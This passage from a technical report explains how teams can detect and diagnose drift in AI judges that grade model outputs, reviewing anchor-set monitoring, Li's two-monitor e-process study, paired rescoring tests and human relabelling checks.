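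The artificial shifts suit the method well because the errors come from a recognisable group of items that becomes more common. The census data are a harder test. How income depends on age, education and other features probably varies between states, which may be one reason the method missed about half of the harmful shifts there.

The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that false flags don't become more common after the baseline. This assumption held in only about half of the shifts, although in the others the increase was often less than one percentage point.

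This approach can correctly detect drift but overstate its size, as the earlier example shows. In that example, 20% of items look suspicious, and humans disagree with the judge on 45% of those and 7.5% of the rest. If the suspicious share rises to 47%, the overall disagreement rate rises from 15% to 25%, so an alarm would be correct. But the method would estimate that correct flags had risen by 27 percentage points, when the true rise was 12, because it would also count the increase in false flags.

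If disagreement instead rises from 7.5% to 20% among the ordinary items, the overall rate again reaches 25%, but the flagged share stays at 20%, so the monitor never detects the change. An update to the judge could cause this. Retraining the second model would require new human labels.

Later work confirms this weakness. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) studies models that rank shares. It proves that when only the relation between items and outcomes changes, no summary of a fixed error predictor's scores can detect the change better than chance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a related detector and warns that a low estimate of harm can mean either that there is no harm or that the model's confidence has become badly wrong. None of these studies tests an error predictor on an AI judge.

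### Using proxies to decide when and where to label

Hinder and colleagues recommend finding possible change points without labels and then checking them with a suitable test. For an AI judge, this means collecting an extra batch of human labels after a proxy alarm, before replacing the judge.

Suppose the judge's score distribution jumps. The team could have humans label 200 random items from after the jump, and conclude that the judge has drifted if the humans disagree with it on at least 43. This test has about a 1% chance of a false alarm at the baseline disagreement rate and about an 89% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. It takes more labels than the CUSUM's average of 121, but the team could have an answer in days instead of 2.4 weeks.

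Proxies can also help the team choose which items to label. If the items have shifted towards a new topic, the team could label more items on that topic. If a second judge has started to differ from the first on medical questions, the team could label a random sample of medical questions and compare the results with the baseline for that topic. Labelling only the items the judges disagree on would make the first judge look worse than it is, and many of those items may be ambiguous enough to need two reviewers.

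Unlabelled items can also help to interpret the labels. In *Model-X Change-Point Detection of Conditional Distribution*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2025) test whether the relationship between items and outcomes has changed. The test needs labelled data, but they use plentiful unlabelled data to estimate how the mix of items has changed over time. This makes them less likely to mistake a change in the mix for a change in the relationship.

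The team still needs its weekly random labels, because no proxy will detect a change in the human standard alone. Cutting the random sample from 50 labels a week to 25 would free 1,300 labels a year, enough for six extra batches of 200. But the mean delay in detecting a sudden ten-point rise that the proxies miss would increase from 2.4 weeks to 4.1. The longer delay is worth accepting if the provider often updates the judge without notice, but not if the team often revises its labelling guidelines.

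## Telling a changed judge from changed work

An alarm on the disagreement rate doesn't show whether the judge, the items or the human standard has changed, and a fall in average scores may also mean the product got worse. Each cause calls for a different response. If a new version of the judge is grading more strictly, for example, rolling back a product update would be a mistake.

An anchor set can separate some of these causes. It is a fixed set of items that humans labelled once and the current judge rescores at intervals. The judge here includes its instructions and the code that reads its verdicts. Because the items and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can change how often it disagrees with the labels. If the team in the running example measured its baseline on 200 random items, it can reuse them as anchors. The judge disagreed with humans on about 30 of them at the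 start. If it now disagrees on 50, it has probably changed.

### Li's two monitors

Li's study is the main test of anchors for AI judges. In it, a hypothetical team uses a strong AI judge to monitor a product. A cheap judge scores every output, and the strong judge scores a random 30% of them. The main monitor raises an alarm when the strong judge's scores drop on any topic. It uses prediction-powered e-values, with the cheap judge as the predictor.

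A second monitor uses the anchors. After every fifth output, the strong judge scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the monitor records

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor is an e-process, so it works like a gambler who bets that the average gap has moved away from its baseline. There is one gambler for each measure of quality and each direction of change. With five measures, that makes ten gamblers, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of them turns $1 into $100. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 10%.

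A simple rule turns the two monitors into a verdict:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is no drift.
- If the anchor monitor raises an alarm, and does so no more than W outputs after any main alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed.
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet for the next W outputs, the verdict is that the product changed.

The guard window W is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores that the main monitor tracks, so the main alarm may come first.

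Li tested this on two datasets of 1,498 items with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot answers rated on five measures, such as helpfulness and correctness, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts rated on four. Each test stream had 1,200 outputs with a change after the first 300, and Li ran 60 streams for each condition.

Two of the judge changes were real. In one, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by up to 0.07. In the other, the model stayed the same, but a new prompt instructing it to be strict and pick the lower score when undecided lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. Li also tested an artificial drop of 0.25.

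### Detection and blame

The more lenient model was hard to detect without frequent anchor scores:

| Anchors | Frequency of anchor scores | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 outputs | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Every 8 outputs | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Every 5 outputs | 100% | 83% |

Only 900 outputs followed the change, so the monitor in the first row received 45 anchor scores, compared with 180 in the last. Li increased both the number of anchors and how often they were scored, but the frequency probably mattered more, because a score from a larger set contains no more evidence than a score from a smaller one. In the last row, the median delay was 498 outputs on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or roughly 100 and 110 anchor scores.

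The rule never attributed the lenient model's effect on scores to the product, but this was an easy test because the main monitor detects only falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. The stricter prompt is a better test because it can trigger both monitors. The next table shows how often the rule wrongly attributed a score change to the product in 120 runs with that prompt. In half of these runs, the product had also got worse.

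| Guard window | Product blamed, HelpSteer2 | Product blamed, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

TL;DR did better because the prompt lowered its scores more. The anchor alarm came after a median of 205 outputs on TL;DR and 370 on HelpSteer2. (Li describes the perfect result as 240 out of 240, but the two groups of runs add up to 120.) Widening the window didn't reduce the number of real product declines the monitor caught (41 of 60 on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR), but it makes the team wait longer before it can blame the product.

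Too few anchor scores can be worse than none. With the artificial drop, 50 anchors, an anchor score every 20 outputs and a window of 50, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and an anchor score every five outputs, it made this error in no runs on HelpSteer2 and six on TL;DR. The errors occurred because the main monitor received the changed judge's scores so often that it raised an alarm long before the infrequent anchor scores could trigger one.

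When the judge and the product both changed, Li counted "judge" as the right verdict because a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy. That is reasonable, but a team that stops investigating after this verdict would miss a real decline in its product.

The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output, and the anchors accounted for 20 of those percentage points. A version that cost 21% as much missed most product declines. Li also let the main monitor query the strong judge more often as evidence of a decline grew. This approach caught about as many mild declines as a fixed 20% sample (47% compared with 50%) for slightly less money.

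### Other detectors on the same anchor scores

Li then gave the same anchor scores to two other detectors. One was the rolling-window z-test described earlier, and the other was Page-Hinkley, with a threshold that Li calibrated on 60 stable streams. Each cell gives HelpSteer2 first and TL;DR second:

| Detector | False alarms on stable streams | Lenient model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
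|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The e-process detected 97% of changes here but 100% in the earlier table with the same settings. The difference is probably because this comparison leaves out two runs in which the alarm came before the change. The z-test raised its alarm too early in 16 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR, so its detections are weak evidence of a change.

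The case against Page-Hinkley is weaker because its results also depend on its tolerance setting. Li's formula halves the gap, which leaves a shift of at most 0.036 for the lenient model, and a tolerance of about that size would cancel it. A CUSUM designed for a shift this small might have come much closer to the e-process's performance.

### How far the results go

All of Li's changes were sudden, as changes of judge model usually are. But a team that adjusts its judge's prompt every week could produce a series of small steps, which the study doesn't test.

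The 60 runs also provide less evidence than they seem to, because Li drew every stream from the same 1,498 items, so the runs differ only in which items came up and in what order. A detection rate of 60 out of 60 shows that the monitor reliably detects one particular replacement of one model by another, but not how often it would catch the next update from a different provider. Li also reports good results across 47 combinations of topic and measure, but these add little evidence because the anchor monitor never uses the topic.

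The lenient "version change" was a switch from a larger model to a smaller one from a newer generation. A provider's unannounced update could be much subtler.

Finally, each judge scored each item only once and the simulations replayed the stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor exactly the same score. Real judges are less consistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. The pairs were deliberately close and their order varied, so this figure is probably high, but setting the models' randomness to zero didn't eliminate the inconsistency.

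### Rescoring every anchor at once

At Li's price of $0.00156 per verdict, the strong judge could score all 200 anchors for about 31 cents. Running Li's monitor on a single stream of 1,200 outputs, which includes 240 anchor scores, costs more than that. This raises the question of what a team gains by spreading the scores out.

Rescoring the whole set allows a paired comparison with the old judge's stored scores on the same anchors. For each anchor, the human label cancels out:

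(new score − human score) − (old score − human score) = new score − old score

Li's monitor instead compares a few random gaps with an average, so the large differences in the gap from one anchor to another add noise to the comparison that pairing removes.

Li's data allow a rough estimate of the benefit. On HelpSteer2, the lenient model rated helpfulness 0.064 higher on average and gave 63.6% of items the same score. If the remaining scores each moved by one step of 0.25, the standard deviation of the change is about 0.137. With 200 anchors, the standard error is 0.0097, so the shift is 6.6 standard errors. It would still be about three standard errors if every changed score had moved by two steps. One batch of 200 anchors would therefore almost certainly reveal the change within minutes.

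Testing repeated batches requires a stricter threshold. A team that tested five measures every day for two years would run about 3,650 tests. To expect only one false alarm in that time, it would need a threshold of about 3.6 standard errors. The helpfulness shift is well above this threshold.

For pass/fail verdicts, the paired test is McNemar's, which Yang and colleagues used to compare successive judges. It counts only the items that exactly one of the two judges got right. Suppose the judge in the running example is noisy, so that two runs of the same version differ on about 20 of the 200 anchors, half in each direction. An update then adds 20 new errors. The team should expect about 30 anchors to go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, which gives

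(30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) = 3.2 standard errors

Comparing two separate samples of 200 items, with disagreement rates of 15% and 25%, would give a z-statistic of only 2.5. A noisy judge should score each anchor several times at the start, because random error in a single stored score would affect every later comparison.

Batches also make the guard window unnecessary. After a main alarm, Li's rule waits for up to 300 more outputs to see whether the anchor scores also change, but the team could rescore all the anchors immediately.

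Spreading out the scores still has two advantages. The e-process keeps its limit on false alarms however long it runs, and the team samples the judge at all hours. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider might switch to a lighter model during peak traffic, which a batch at 3 a.m. would miss. But a team can get most of the second advantage by spreading one batch over a day. In the running example, scoring an anchor after every fifth item would mean 20,000 anchor scores a week and cost about $31. A daily batch of 200 would cost about $2.20 a week.

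The team can use an even cheaper check to decide when to rescore. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" every hour, request one token in reply and compare its probabilities for possible tokens. This would cost about $0.14 a year. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 model endpoints, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace supplied the probabilities. The check also reacts to changes in a provider's hardware or software, and it can't detect edits a team makes to its own judge's prompt. The team still needs the anchors to find out whether a detected change matters.

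### Changes that an average hides

Li's monitor tracks the average gap, which can hold steady while a judge changes a great deal. Zhang and Yang found an example when they compared Gemma 4 with Gemma 3 as judges of research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter on the weakest third by 0.80 standard deviations, but more lenient on the middle third by 0.20 and on the strongest third by 0.43. The shift over the whole set was only 0.11.

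Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a team starts using a new judge. It asks three questions in order:

1. Can the new judge still tell good items from bad ones? If it gives more than half of them the same score, or barely separates items with known flaws from clean ones, the team shouldn't use it.
2. Does it rank the items differently, by more than either judge's own inconsistency would explain? If so, the team should rescore its old items or keep the old judge.
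3. Has only the general level of the scores moved? The team can then adjust the new scores to match the old scale.

An alarm from Li's monitor can't distinguish these cases. In the second case, adjusting the scale won't restore the old ranking. Even in the third, it may not fully correct the scores. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two judges put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the pass mark, and adjusting the scores only reduced this to 19%.

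The shift measured on anchors can also be larger or smaller than the shift on other proposals. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors, almost three times its shift on the other proposals. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 stricter on the anchors and 0.73 on the rest. Half of the anchors were deliberately clean or flawed, so they weren't typical of the proposals. A team that wants to estimate how much a change matters should pick most of its anchors at random.

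A change in the judge that affects only one topic can also be hard to detect. Li's monitor pools all topics because splitting 200 anchors among them would leave few for each. If 20 anchors are legal questions and an update adds errors on six of them, the overall disagreement rate on the anchors rises by only three points. A team that particularly cares about legal questions would need to include more of them among the anchors.

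### When the anchors stay silent

*PromptOps* (2026), a paper on keeping judges' prompts up to date, defines judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement when the cases it evaluates change. Li uses the same term for a change in the judge itself, which is the only one of the two that anchors detect.

Suppose that a new topic makes up 20% of the items in the running example, and that the judge disagrees with humans on 65% of them. The overall disagreement rate is then

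0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 65% = 25%

This is the full ten-point rise, but the judge's verdicts on the anchors haven't changed, and they still disagree with the labels on 30 of 200. More anchors or more frequent scores wouldn't help, because no anchors come from the new topic.

Li's rule can give the wrong verdict here. If the judge wrongly fails good answers on the new topic, its average score falls and the main monitor raises an alarm. The anchor scores stay steady, so the rule attributes the drop to the product, and the team might roll back an update that was working well. Li proves that a change in the product can't move the anchor scores, but steady anchor scores don't prove that the product got worse, because the judge may never have been good at this kind of item. The team needs human labels on new items to find out.

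The anchors also don't detect a change in the human standard alone, because their labels reflect the old standard. If the team then rewrites the judge's prompt to match the new standard, the anchors will trigger an alarm even though the judge has improved.

People have to label the anchors again to detect a new standard, much as testing organisations rescore old exam answers. NAEP, the main national assessment of American school pupils, does this. NCES, the government agency responsible for it, says agreement between old and new scores should be within 8 percent of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year, or within 10 percent for items with four to six score points. A larger gap leads to an investigation.

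The earlier agreement matters because people never repeat all of their labels. Suppose two reviewers originally differed on 12% of the anchors. If nothing has changed, about 24 of 200 new labels should differ from the old ones. Forty would be about 3.5 standard errors too many, although it would only just reach the NAEP margin if the 8 percent means percentage points. The team should also check the direction of the changes. If 32 of the 40 labels went from pass to fail, reviewers have probably become stricter. An even split would suggest that they have become less consistent. To make this comparison, the team needs a second set of labels from the beginning, as in Donoghue and Sgammato's method.

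### Combining three checks

The team now has three checks. The judge can score the anchors again, humans can label fresh items, and humans can label the anchors again. Each check can come out steady or changed, which gives eight patterns:

| Judge's verdicts on anchors | Disagreement on fresh items | Human labels on anchors | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | No drift. If average scores have fallen, the work has probably got worse. |
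| Changed | Higher | Steady | The judge has changed for the worse. |
| Changed | Steady | Steady | The judge has changed, but without much net effect on current items. |
| Steady | Higher | Steady | The items have changed, and the judge does worse on the new mix. |
| Steady | Higher | Changed | The human standard has changed and the judge hasn't followed. |
| Steady | Steady | Changed | The standard has changed mainly for older kinds of item, or the new labels are unreliable. |
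| Changed | Higher | Changed | Both the judge and the standard have changed, in different ways. |
| Changed | Steady | Changed | Both have changed in the same way, for example after a revised guideline and a matching prompt. |

The fourth row covers cases where a new topic has appeared, the judged system has improved and started making subtler mistakes, or the system is failing more often, which can raise disagreement by itself. Comparing disagreement rates by topic and by human verdict would help to tell these cases apart.

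The money and work each check takes suggests starting with the weekly labels of fresh items, which the team already has and which usually trigger the alarm. Rescoring the anchors should come next, since it costs 31 cents and takes minutes. Relabelling 200 anchors takes as much work as four weeks of normal labelling. It makes sense when the judge's verdicts on the anchors are steady but disagreement on fresh items has risen, or when the team has just revised its guidelines.

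If the judge's verdicts on the anchors have changed and disagreement with humans has risen, the items may have changed too. If the old version of the judge is still available, the team can run it on the most recent human-labelled items. Suppose disagreement has risen from 15% to 25%. If the old judge disagrees with humans on only 15% of the recent items, the new judge explains the whole rise. If the old judge also disagrees on 25%, the cause lies elsewhere, even though the judge has changed. A team should run this comparison before the provider retires the old version.

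### How anchors age

An anchor set becomes less useful as the product and its users change. After a year, the anchors may cover none of the topics that now matter most, and their outputs may come from a system the team has replaced. A new judge could then grade the anchors accurately but grade current work badly.

The judge may also have seen the anchors before. Zhang and Yang drew their proposals from machine-learning conference submissions and asked judges to identify the source papers. The newer Qwen model correctly identified 29% of them, and the older one 12%. The evidence that recognition affected the scores was weak, but private items avoid the risk. A team also shouldn't tune the judge's prompt to match the anchor labels, because agreement on the anchors would then overstate agreement on other items.

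Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically but doesn't say how often. In the running example, the weekly labels can supply replacements without extra labelling. Each quarter, the team could replace the 50 oldest anchors with 50 randomly chosen items that humans have recently labelled, so that the whole set is renewed in a year.

Refreshing the anchor set can hide drift because the stored scores for the new anchors come from the current judge. The team should rescore the whole old set just before each refresh and keep a few dozen of the original anchors permanently. When the guidelines change, the team should relabel the retained anchors too and keep their old labels alongside the new ones.
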